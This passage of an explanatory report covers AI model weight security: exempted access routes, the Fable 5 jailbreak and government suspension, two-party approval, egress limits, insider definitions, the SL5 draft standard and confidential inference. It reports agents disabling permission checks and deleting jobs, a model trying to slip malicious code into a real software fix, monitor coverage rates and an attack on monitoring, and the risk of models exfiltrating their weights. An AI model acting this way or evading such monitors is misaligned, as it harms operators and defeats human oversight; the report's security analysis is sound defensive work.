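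Anthropic adds that finding this gap makes it more likely that others exist. thezvi thinks this is the right concern and credits the company with disclosing failures it could have kept quiet. But outsiders have little to check the account against. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in Anthropic's governance, can request an external review of these reports but has not done so.

### Exempted routes

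Both failures occurred on what could be called an exempted route, a way of reaching the model with some of the usual checks switched off. The main access controls did not fail in either case. The contractors' access did not run through the production service that ordinary customers use, and the classifiers were missing only on the feedback platforms.

Developers have good reasons to create such routes. People who rate a model's answers may need to see them unfiltered, and safety testers want to know what the model does without its safeguards. In plans from October 2024 that still stand on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said it would sometimes adjust the safeguards for a partner and compensate by vetting that partner more thoroughly, considering the partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of the intended use. On the feedback platforms, Anthropic removed the filters without doing this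 vetting.

Exemptions can also outlive the reason for them. rud.is recounts another incident from the August report, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic found out about the agents because the jobs had disappeared.

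Outside testing bodies also have exempted routes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. It deliberately gave them internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 ran without its normal safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine repair to someone else's software. The Institute was entitled to use the model this way, so a perfect list of admitted users would not have prevented these actions. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

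An auditor is more likely to find routes like these by starting with the servers that run the model, and listing every account, key and flag that gives access to them, than by starting with the official access process. For each one, the auditor can ask who vetted the users, which checks are turned off, who approved the exemption, and when it expires. The developer should review the list again whenever it installs a new model, because an exemption granted for a weaker model may carry over to a stronger one without anyone deciding that it should.

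A simple test would probably have exposed the missing classifiers within days. The developer uses every route to send a harmless request that the classifier is set to block, then checks whether each one is blocked and logged. Blocking and logging should also have separate switches. Anthropic might still have had a reason to show its feedback workers unfiltered answers, but with logging on, reviewers would have received the alerts from the first month.

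### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of vetted partners Claude Mythos 5. The two models have identical weights, according to rud.is, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block more. One set of weights was therefore in two release states at once. Anyone who bypassed Fable 5's classifiers would get some of what Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

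Three days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company disabled the models for all customers because it saw no other way to be certain of complying, TechRadar reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality.

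The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safety restrictions. Researchers at Amazon had documented one that got Fable 5 to give dangerous answers about software flaws, according to the business site American Companies. Anthropic objected that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak. It also called the issue relatively simple, in a statement quoted in devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. It is unclear from the public accounts who was right about the danger.

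The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic disabled the models the same day. Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models, also suspended Fable 5 for all its users. On 26 June the government allowed a limited group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to customers on 1 July, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported. The order had lasted 18 days. The model returned with a new classifier that, according to American Companies, blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of tested attempts.

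No government could have closed gpt-oss or Mistral Large 4 in this way and let it return with a better safeguard. But during the 18 days that Fable 5 was closed, Anthropic could not reopen it without defying the order, and only the Department of Commerce could lift the order.

The order also had no effect on what people had already obtained. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and customers kept every answer they had saved. An answer that describes a software flaw stays useful to an attacker until users install a fix. The researchers who had found the jailbreak still knew it, and Anthropic could only make it less useful by improving the classifier. Anthropic also cannot take back what the forum members learned in their two weeks with Mythos Preview, or what the Glasswing partners learned about the 10,000 flaws they found, which they could keep repairing while the newer models were switched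 off.

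## Who can reach the weights inside a company: two-party authorization and egress limits

The people who used Mythos Preview without permission never obtained its weights, because separate controls protect the weight file. Some people and machines always have access to that file, because researchers train the model further, engineers copy it to new data centres, and servers must load it to answer customers. The developer therefore has to keep their number small and notice when anyone else gains access.

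In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combines safeguards against misuse with protection against theft. ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's own policy and is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, but could not rule it out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes some of more than 100 new security controls, which are meant to stop criminals, terrorists, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targets Anthropic.

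### A request for access, step by step

Some controls apply before an engineer asks to work directly with the weights. Her laptop runs only programs that Anthropic has approved in advance, so malware in a file she opens by mistake should not be able to run. Anthropic claims this only for less sophisticated malware, since a skilled attacker may be able to use the programs already on the machine. She must also use a laptop that Anthropic manages, which keeps out a thief who has her password but not her computer.

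She then proves her identity with a physical security key. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that each key is tied to the genuine site, so a fake login page can collect little from her. An attacker could still steal the token that proves she has logged in, so the servers reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations.

The employee then writes down why she needs the weights, and a second person has to approve the request at the time. Requiring a second approval stops an attacker who controls a single account, as well as an employee acting alone. The approver can check the written reason, and investigators can read it later.

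The permission expires automatically after a limited time. Without an expiry date, the list of people with access keeps growing, because people are added when they have a good reason and nobody remembers to remove them. The most powerful cloud accounts also require a new login every hour, so a stolen session soon stops working. An hour is still long enough for a theft, because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry two terabytes in 27 minutes.

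While an engineer works, Anthropic collects security logs from across its systems and searches them automatically for unusual activity. It also sets up honeypots, which are decoys that an honest employee has no reason to touch. The logs can help staff detect a theft early enough to stop it. If the engineer tries to save the weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, another control should block her.

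### How two-party approval can fail

Under two-party authorization, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and the way the approver is chosen affects how hard it is to find one. Suppose one approver in a hundred would help a thief. If the system picks the approver at random, a dishonest requester has a 1% chance of getting a willing one. If she can choose among 100 approvers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is willing, though she still has to work out who. Anthropic's 2025 report does not specify who picks the second person, and the company removed part of its description of this control from the February report for public safety reasons.

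An honest approver can also be careless. Someone who sees twenty reasonable requests a day will probably approve the twenty-first without much thought. A company could measure this by sending its approvers fake requests with poor justifications and counting how many they approve.

Two-party approval also applies only when a person requests access. Servers load the weights automatically, so anyone who can change their software may be able to reach the weights without making a request. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews and digital signatures for some changes to sensitive code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. A stricter approach is to split a decryption key among several people, so that rewriting the approval software doesn't help an attacker.

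Exceptions are harder to judge from outside. Among its unfinished work in 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", without saying how many there were or what they allowed. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested improvements. Anthropic also holds general security certifications, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Security or related roles made up 5.2% of its workforce, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had anticipated in its standard. An outsider can't tell from this whether someone can still reach the weights with only one approval, and an auditor would need Anthropic's list of exceptions to find out.

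### Egress limits: making theft slow

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Most of Anthropic's controls are standard practice at other security-conscious companies, but Anthropic describes egress limits as more specific to AI because they take advantage of the weights' enormous size.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A thief can shorten this by compressing each weight from sixteen bits to four, which usually lowers the model's quality somewhat but leaves it useful.

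| Speed limit | Full file (2 TB) | Compressed file (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

Limiting transfer speed helps only if someone notices the copying before it finishes. Outsiders could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic received a tip. If a theft of weights went unnoticed for that long, a limit of 10 Mbit/s would prevent the thief from copying the full file, but not the compressed one. A company can calculate the limit it needs by dividing the size of the smallest useful copy by the longest time a theft could plausibly go unnoticed. For half a terabyte and two weeks, the limit is 3.3 Mbit/s.

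The egress limit protects only large files. At 1 Mbit/s, a 256-bit decryption key can be sent out in about a quarter of a millisecond. An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a badly guarded backup, needs only that key, and the limit won't stop them from taking it.

### Where the limit has to sit

A busy public service sends out far more data than these limits allow. If a million people are reading answers at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, the service sends 1.6 Gbit/s of plain text, not counting images, files or network overhead. A limit of 10 Mbit/s would be enough for about 6,000 of those people.

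A single limit on the whole company's outbound traffic would therefore have to be too high to protect much. At 1.6 Gbit/s, the full weights file could leave in less than three hours. A thief could make the transfer harder to notice by keeping it to 1% of the traffic, and would still finish in about twelve days.

The egress limit has to apply to each group of servers that runs a copy of the model. Websites, downloads and customer files can stay outside it. A group that answers 500 people at a time needs 0.8 Mbit/s for their text, so a limit of 1 Mbit/s is enough. At that rate, stealing the full weights file from the group would take at least 185 days.

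But serving a million people takes 2,000 such groups. An intruder who controlled all of them could take a different piece of the file from each, using only that group's spare 0.2 Mbit/s, and have the whole model in about 11 hours. The company therefore also has to watch the combined traffic. It has to enforce the limits on separate equipment, because an intruder who has taken over a server can turn off any limit that runs on it.

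An egress limit also slows the company's own transfers. Sending a new model to a data centre at 10 Mbit/s would take 18.5 days, so engineers will want a faster route. That route needs at least as much protection as the weights, with a fixed list of destinations and two people approving each use. Having fewer copies makes this easier, and RAND advised developers in 2024 to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems. A network limit can't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and the draft standard for SL5 adds stricter physical limits.

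Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary in 2025 and published no figures for them. It expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the company. Work on the limits also helped Anthropic by making it find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

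### Who counts as an insider

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres, where Anthropic depends on their staff and security measures. Late in 2025, this led to a public dispute over whether Anthropic was meeting its own standard.

Anthropic had promised to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. Critics argued that the cloud companies could have such teams. They said a team with a senior executive's backing could reach the machines that run Claude, alter the access records and copy the weights from memory. They thought Anthropic's promise covered such an attack because it would require neither a government's help nor novel hacking techniques. They doubted that Anthropic could prevent it and concluded that the company was probably breaking its own policy.

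Anthropic's policy, reprinted in its 2025 report, lists "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 should withstand, but a footnote excludes "sophisticated" insiders. These are people who have standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to those systems. Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3.

Anthropic staff replied that the company applied the same protections in the cloud as elsewhere and had made no exceptions, though they could not discuss particular partners. They also argued that the exclusion covered the attack the critics described, because in the security field an insider can be anyone with authorized access, regardless of employer. They doubted that a cloud company would take such a risk, and said they worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups for models at this level.

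The critics answered that the footnote was attached to the words "internal employees", which hardly describes people who work for another company. They estimated that the exclusion, as Anthropic read it, might cover two or three thousand people, when they had expected 50 to 100. One of the staff members then said he had meant people with permission to use the weights themselves. He did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process" the weights, and he did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had that permission.

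This narrowed the exclusion but weakened Anthropic's defence. A data-centre manager with no permission to touch the weights would no longer be an excluded insider, so Anthropic's promise would cover a theft by that manager. The question was then whether the manager could get the weights out. A defender of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is supposed to prevent any Amazon employee from reading customers' data. An outside security firm had found no gaps in it. The critics replied that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have often found ways into it, and that Anthropic itself had called for hardware protections that most data centres did not yet have.

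The critics had the better reading of the text, but nobody showed that such a theft would succeed. The critic who started the dispute objected that outsiders could not tell what Anthropic had promised, though he did not think its choice was especially reckless. Outsiders also can't determine whether the theft would succeed, because the evidence is in private contracts and access records. Anthropic's 2025 report says partners must have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval by several people for code changes, but it does not show how Anthropic checks them.

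Anyone at Anthropic who can use the two-party system to request access to the weights is a "sophisticated" insider under the footnote's definition. The ASL-3 commitment therefore doesn't cover attacks by a dishonest requester, although the second approver is there partly to stop them. It still covers attacks by a criminal group that takes over an honest requester's account.

The staff member said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the definition almost word for word in an appendix on weight security that does not mention cloud companies' staff. Anthropic also said the lists of required controls in earlier versions of its policy had been too rigid.

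### What Anthropic leaves undefended

The same February report says that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment than Anthropic had yet made. Anthropic repeated this in August and added that no other frontier developer met that standard either, according to rud.is. It listed ten main controls, much the same as in February, but redacted its caveats on six without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have known weaknesses.

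Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights could also become more attractive as hosted models become harder to misuse or distil, so a developer that tightens its customer checks should expect more theft attempts.

The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't claim to meet that standard itself. The recommendation makes sense because a chief executive can pressure both people in a two-party authorization system.

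AI models are also insiders, because Anthropic's staff use Claude for much of their technical work, sometimes with no person overseeing each step. The company assesses the risk that a model could copy its own weights to an outside computer. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors in August checked 25% of the significant actions taken by its common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. At the 0.2% rate, a monitor that picked requests independently would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one of 100 harmful requests, and it would still have to recognise the harm.

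A staff member of METR, which tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking this monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during tests, and that the company discovered this only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's agents had caused trouble. He is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. This is a good argument for egress limits, because they slow down a model as much as they slow down an employee or a hacker.

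### OpenAI's security record

OpenAI tightened its rules after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report from that July, nothing could connect to the internet without specific approval, a rule meant to protect the weights. OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers with no outside connection and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. Since 2024 it had also restricted who could know about certain projects. Staff working on the model o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

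Current and former employees later described much looser security. In a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had been warning its leaders about security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Most of the code was in one shared repository, and anyone with access could see details of projects they didn't work on. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, which employees often modified for their own work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

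OpenAI replied that the shared repository holds neither the weights nor critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, strictly controlled repositories. It says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026, according to one source, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. The 2025 and 2026 accounts can both be true, since a company can guard its weights carefully while leaving most of its code open to all its programmers.

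Outsiders have got into OpenAI's systems at least twice. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from internal Slack channels, which OpenAI said were open to the whole company. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to help them break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts, then used those accounts to reach internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and took steps against similar attacks. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

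On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested a man who was then an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Reuters reported that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. These are accusations, and his lawyers did not respond to a request for comment. Two-party authorization and egress limits would not stop someone from recording conversations this way, because spoken secrets don't pass through the systems that hold the weights.

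Reuters did not report a theft of weights in any of these cases. Stolen code and conversations can still help a later attacker by revealing where the weights are and who can approve access to them. Anthropic has had a similar break-in. In late October, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had got into Slack channels where Anthropic employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

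### The December 2026 rating

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed both companies at or just below RAND's SL3. Daily Sabah reports that Reuters could not verify this, and does not say who carried out the assessments. newmoney's Greek summary stresses that the rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack and does not mean that anyone has stolen a model.

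The rating is plausible for Anthropic, whoever the sources are. A company at SL3 should withstand insiders such as disgruntled employees, but Anthropic makes no promise about insiders who can request access to the weights. This alone could put the company just below SL3. OpenAI's position is harder to check because the reports about its code and offices contain little about how it protects the weights.

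Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House and has studied the two companies' security practices, said neither was fully at SL3. She said stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development. She also thought the companies would need classified threat assessments from the US government. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the government should require the companies to do much more.

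Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported by ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, supported giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to test how well the safeguards work. They could then check the list of exceptions, the egress limits and the cloud companies' controls, none of which the public can check now.

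## Isolating weights from state attackers: the SL5 draft standard

Security staff from both companies have contributed to a plan for stopping the state-backed attackers that neither company can yet withstand. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer would have to build to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale. Six members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, wrote the draft. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) put the task force at around 40 people. Its technical side alone now has about 100, including engineers from frontier AI companies and government security specialists.

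The acknowledgments name Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security officer. They also name Vijay Bolina, formerly Google DeepMind's top security officer, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The draft standard says that those named do not necessarily endorse everything in it, and the list does not commit their employers to anything.

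The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026. The task force updated its web edition on 4 June but kept the version number, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*. The draft contains 43 controls, written as additions to a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for high-security organisations. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for a level two steps lower. The SL5 draft has fewer because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, and leaves the rest to existing government standards and later versions.

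### The attacker and the developer

The SL5 draft standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public research, work on the theft for years and can spend up to $1 billion. Over four years, that budget comes to $250,000 per expert per year, which might just cover salaries and equipment. The standard also assumes the attacker has state infrastructure and access built up over decades. These are probably more worrying than the budget, since no developer can know whether they include one of its own suppliers.

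The SL5 draft standard is mainly intended for developers close to fully automating AI research. It predicts that such a company will get more value from using its best model for its own research than from selling access to customers, so the standard's network has no public service. The network suits a model in training or internal use, and a developer that wanted to offer hosted access would have to run a copy elsewhere.

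The developer sets the capability thresholds that determine which models need SL5 protection, and the draft has no conditions for lifting that protection. Managers who wanted to sell a model could therefore reclassify it and move the weights to an ordinary data centre. The walls and network controls are meant to stop outsiders and rogue employees, so they would not prevent this.

### A closed network with enclaves inside it

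The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still span several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

This network contains the weight enclaves, which are isolated subnetworks that hold the weights and the machines that load them. A weight enclave might be a rack, a room or a whole building; the draft standard does not yet specify which. It is not a chip feature like the secure enclaves in many processors. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and no network connection may directly link two of them.

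An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature. Nobody may open an interactive coding session there, though many researchers normally work that way. This will seriously inconvenience anyone who studies a model's internals, which takes direct access to the weights and a lot of trial and error. The rest of the SL5 network is less strict, and AI models can write and run their own experiments there in confined environments that do not contain the protected weights.

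A hardware device limits how fast data can leave each enclave. The SL5 draft standard calls for a limit low enough to make theft infeasible even if nobody notices the attempt, but it does not yet give a number. At 1 Mbit/s, an enclave could send out the full output of 625 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token. The draft suggests keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only its answers. If nine tenths of the tokens were reasoning, the same connection would serve 6,250 agents. The draft also notes that the limit protects the weights only as long as the weight file is much larger than the outputs the developer needs.

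Every machine on the SL5 network, including researchers' workstations, has to be in a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle secrets. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and nobody may bring in a phone or any other wireless device. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The shielding is partly a defence against eavesdroppers and partly a precaution because an advanced model could vary its machine's emissions to send messages out.

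### Custodians and escorts

The SL5 draft standard recommends two-party authorization for operations on the weights, and at least one of the two must be a custodian, a member of the highest of five staff tiers. These tiers, called sensitivity levels (SenL), each add obligations to those of the tier below. The developer can enforce two-party authorization with approval software or by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone.

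| Tier | What the tier involves |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access; background form, confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks; new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | The same kind of agreement and checks as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights; intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the company; new screening every 13 months |

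Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff at SenL-4, must be escorted continuously by someone at SenL-5, and the company logs everything the escorted person does.

This rule may be hard to follow in practice. Every workstation on the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, so as the draft is worded, an ordinary researcher must either become a custodian or have one nearby all day. If 500 researchers needed escorts and each custodian could watch five, the company would need 100 custodians just for escorting. Making the researchers custodians instead would let hundreds of people take part in approving weight operations. A later version could avoid both problems by separating permission to enter a Red Zone from permission to approve weight operations.

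### Moving a checkpoint between two sites

Suppose a researcher needs to move a 2-terabyte checkpoint from one site to another. The two sites' enclaves have no direct connection, and the file would take about six months to leave the first enclave at 1 Mbit/s, so the draft requires her to use an encrypted drive.

Two people, one of them a custodian, approve the request. The developer decides what these two have to check. The researcher then needs a program to copy the file, since she can't type commands inside the enclave. If no tested and signed program exists, someone has to write one and get it through testing first. The AI chips encrypt the weights again before any other part of the machine can read them, so the file is unreadable when it reaches the drive.

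She enters the Red Zone through the mantrap without her phone. If she is not at SenL-5, a custodian goes in with her. The drive then leaves the building under "appropriate physical safeguards", but the SL5 draft standard does not specify who carries it, how the decryption key reaches the other site or what happens to the drive afterwards. A careful developer would send the key separately, with different people.

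At the second site, another pair of people takes the drive through another mantrap. They should also check the file's hash against the one recorded at the first site, because the draft requires screening only for data from outside sources, which probably excludes this file. Before the chips there receive the weights, they have to prove their identity and which software they are running (attestation). They then decrypt the weights internally. The checkpoint now exists at both sites and on the drive, so someone has to destroy or erase the drive and record it.

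The drive bypasses the enclave's strongest protection. If the journey takes eight hours, the weights travel at an average of 556 Mbit/s, more than 500 times the speed limit in this example. The developer needs this route, but its safety depends mostly on the people who approve and carry the drive. An attacker with several years and $1 billion has the time and money to look for two who will help. The developer could also limit how many drives may leave each month and have someone outside the approval process count them.

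### What the authors have not solved

Training one model at several sites may become infeasible, because the sites normally have to keep exchanging corrections to the weights (gradients), and a full set can be about as large as the model itself. The SL5 draft standard mentions one speculative solution for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Each site would train on its own, and couriers would exchange the gradients once a day. At that rate, a run that needed 10,000 exchanges would take 27 years, so each site would have to do much more work between exchanges. The draft also leaves open whether long-distance network links can ever be safe from a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row.

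The SL5 draft standard expresses doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough. All employees fill in a version of the form the US government uses for security clearances, but the company can check their answers only against sources that private parties may lawfully use. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring, and the draft has no agreed way to screen foreign staff to the same standard. It suggests that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. Anthropic was able to exclude insiders with access to the weights from its ASL-3 commitment, but a developer at SL5 cannot, because a state would try to recruit them.

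Current AI chips also fall short of the SL5 draft standard, which calls for each chip to keep the rest of the machine out of its memory by itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor for this. Chip makers' security promises usually exclude physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations that are harmless individually but leak data together. One possible remedy is a chip that accepts operations only in an approved order.

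Attacks can also arrive in data the developer brings in. The SL5 draft standard requires everything from outside to wait in a separate staging area while software checks it for poisoned training data and jailbreaks. People must review at least a sample of what the software flags. The draft describes even the best available detection as insufficient against sophisticated attackers, but still requires it, along with investment in better methods.

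Outsiders would have little way to check most of this. The company's chief security officer or site manager certifies that a facility meets the standard, and the SL5 draft standard asks whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Outsiders can verify remotely which software a chip is running, but not whether escorts stay with their visitors or whether staff interviews were thorough. Version 0.1 also does not require the irrecoverable keys that RAND lists at SL5, or specify who may access the keys in an emergency. Both rules matter for reset paths, and later versions may add them, since neither takes years to prepare.

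### Six months from decision to activation

The task force does not expect developers to work under these conditions now, but from 2028 or 2029 it wants them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Two pages from its host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, give different targets. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months, and the profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three.

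Six months is enough only if the buildings, chips and people are ready. A Red Zone needs an unbroken enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling, and pipes and power lines have to enter without breaking it. Builders can easily include this in a new data centre, but adding it to a working one would be much harder. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design for manufacturing, so a developer that asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later generation. Custodians need vetting before they start work, and the company needs people who know how to vet them.

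The consultancy Gladstone AI had already argued that even the most advanced data centres then under construction were probably vulnerable to theft and sabotage, in a report that TIME's *Exclusive Report* covered in April 2025. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote it, feared that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted for the level of security that's required". The report also described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, but the public version omits the details, so outsiders cannot judge the claim. The SL5 draft lets a developer choose its building requirements according to whether it mainly fears theft or also sabotage. A developer that prepares only for theft may later find its building inadequate against sabotage.

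SL5 protection may come too late even if developers start now. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, on the current path, AI research will probably reach its thresholds for automation before anyone reaches SL5. The developer that the draft is meant for would then need the protection before it existed. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. These trials could show whether researchers can work under the rules.

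A model trained before the switch to SL5 will also have spent months on less secure systems, where someone may already have stolen it. An attacker who learns of the decision to switch has up to six months to steal the model before the move. Training the model inside an enclave from the start would be safer. A developer that can't do this should find and delete every older checkpoint when it moves the weights in.

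### Criticism and alternatives

The task force's approach has drawn little direct public criticism. On the technology forum Hacker News, the user jesse__ called protecting the weights an unwinnable game because attackers can always learn from a model by using it. Luis Cosio, one of the draft's authors, replied as luiscosio that some of the work no longer assumed unrestricted access to a model's answers, and that the team was testing air-gapped or very slow connections to it. The objection is strong against a developer that guards its weights closely while selling public access to the same model, but weaker against the SL5 draft, which gives outsiders no way to send the model questions.

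A rival that learns how a developer trained its model can also build a similar one without stealing anything from an enclave. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* addresses this kind of knowledge, which is much harder to contain than a weights file because it is spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of employees, who take it with them when they resign. The SL5 draft includes research and software among the things to protect, but its strictest layer covers only the weights and the machines that use them. RAND expects that protecting knowledge of training methods from the strongest states could also require restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

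RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of SL5 facility that only runs finished models, which RAND believes developers could build with existing technology. It uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. The software is fixed and few people may enter, so RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and trials. The task force's date of 2028 or 2029 is consistent with this proposal, because its network also has to support training and everyday research. A developer could protect a finished model this way while it works out how to train the next one securely.

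No law requires a developer to follow the SL5 draft. The US government has begun related work, and NIST took comments until 25 September 2026 on a voluntary draft on AI data centre security. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications have become requirements for government contractors, and that the new draft places more of the obligations on data centre operators than on the companies that own the models.

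## Weights that decrypt only on approved hardware: confidential inference

Developers can encrypt a model's weights on disk and in transit, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who fully controls the server while the weights are decrypted can copy them. This was the worry behind the dispute over whether cloud companies' staff could steal Claude.

Confidential inference keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a secure enclave, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. A key service releases the decryption key only after the machine has proved which software the enclave is running. In theory, a server could compute with encrypted weights without ever decrypting them, but the known methods are far too slow for large models.

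*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a design for weights that decrypt only on approved hardware. Anthropic's companion post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), describes the version it was building. Anthropic called the work early and did not promise any particular product.

### From encrypted file to running model

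The central mechanism is attested key release, which works in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. It also encrypts the file's key, using a second key that never leaves the key service.
2. A server starts up and measures its own software. Each stage of the startup computes a hash of the next stage before running it, and a security chip records the results.
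3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurements and the public key. This document is the attestation.
4. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, then compares the measurements with its list of approved software.
5. If they match, the key service decrypts the file's key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
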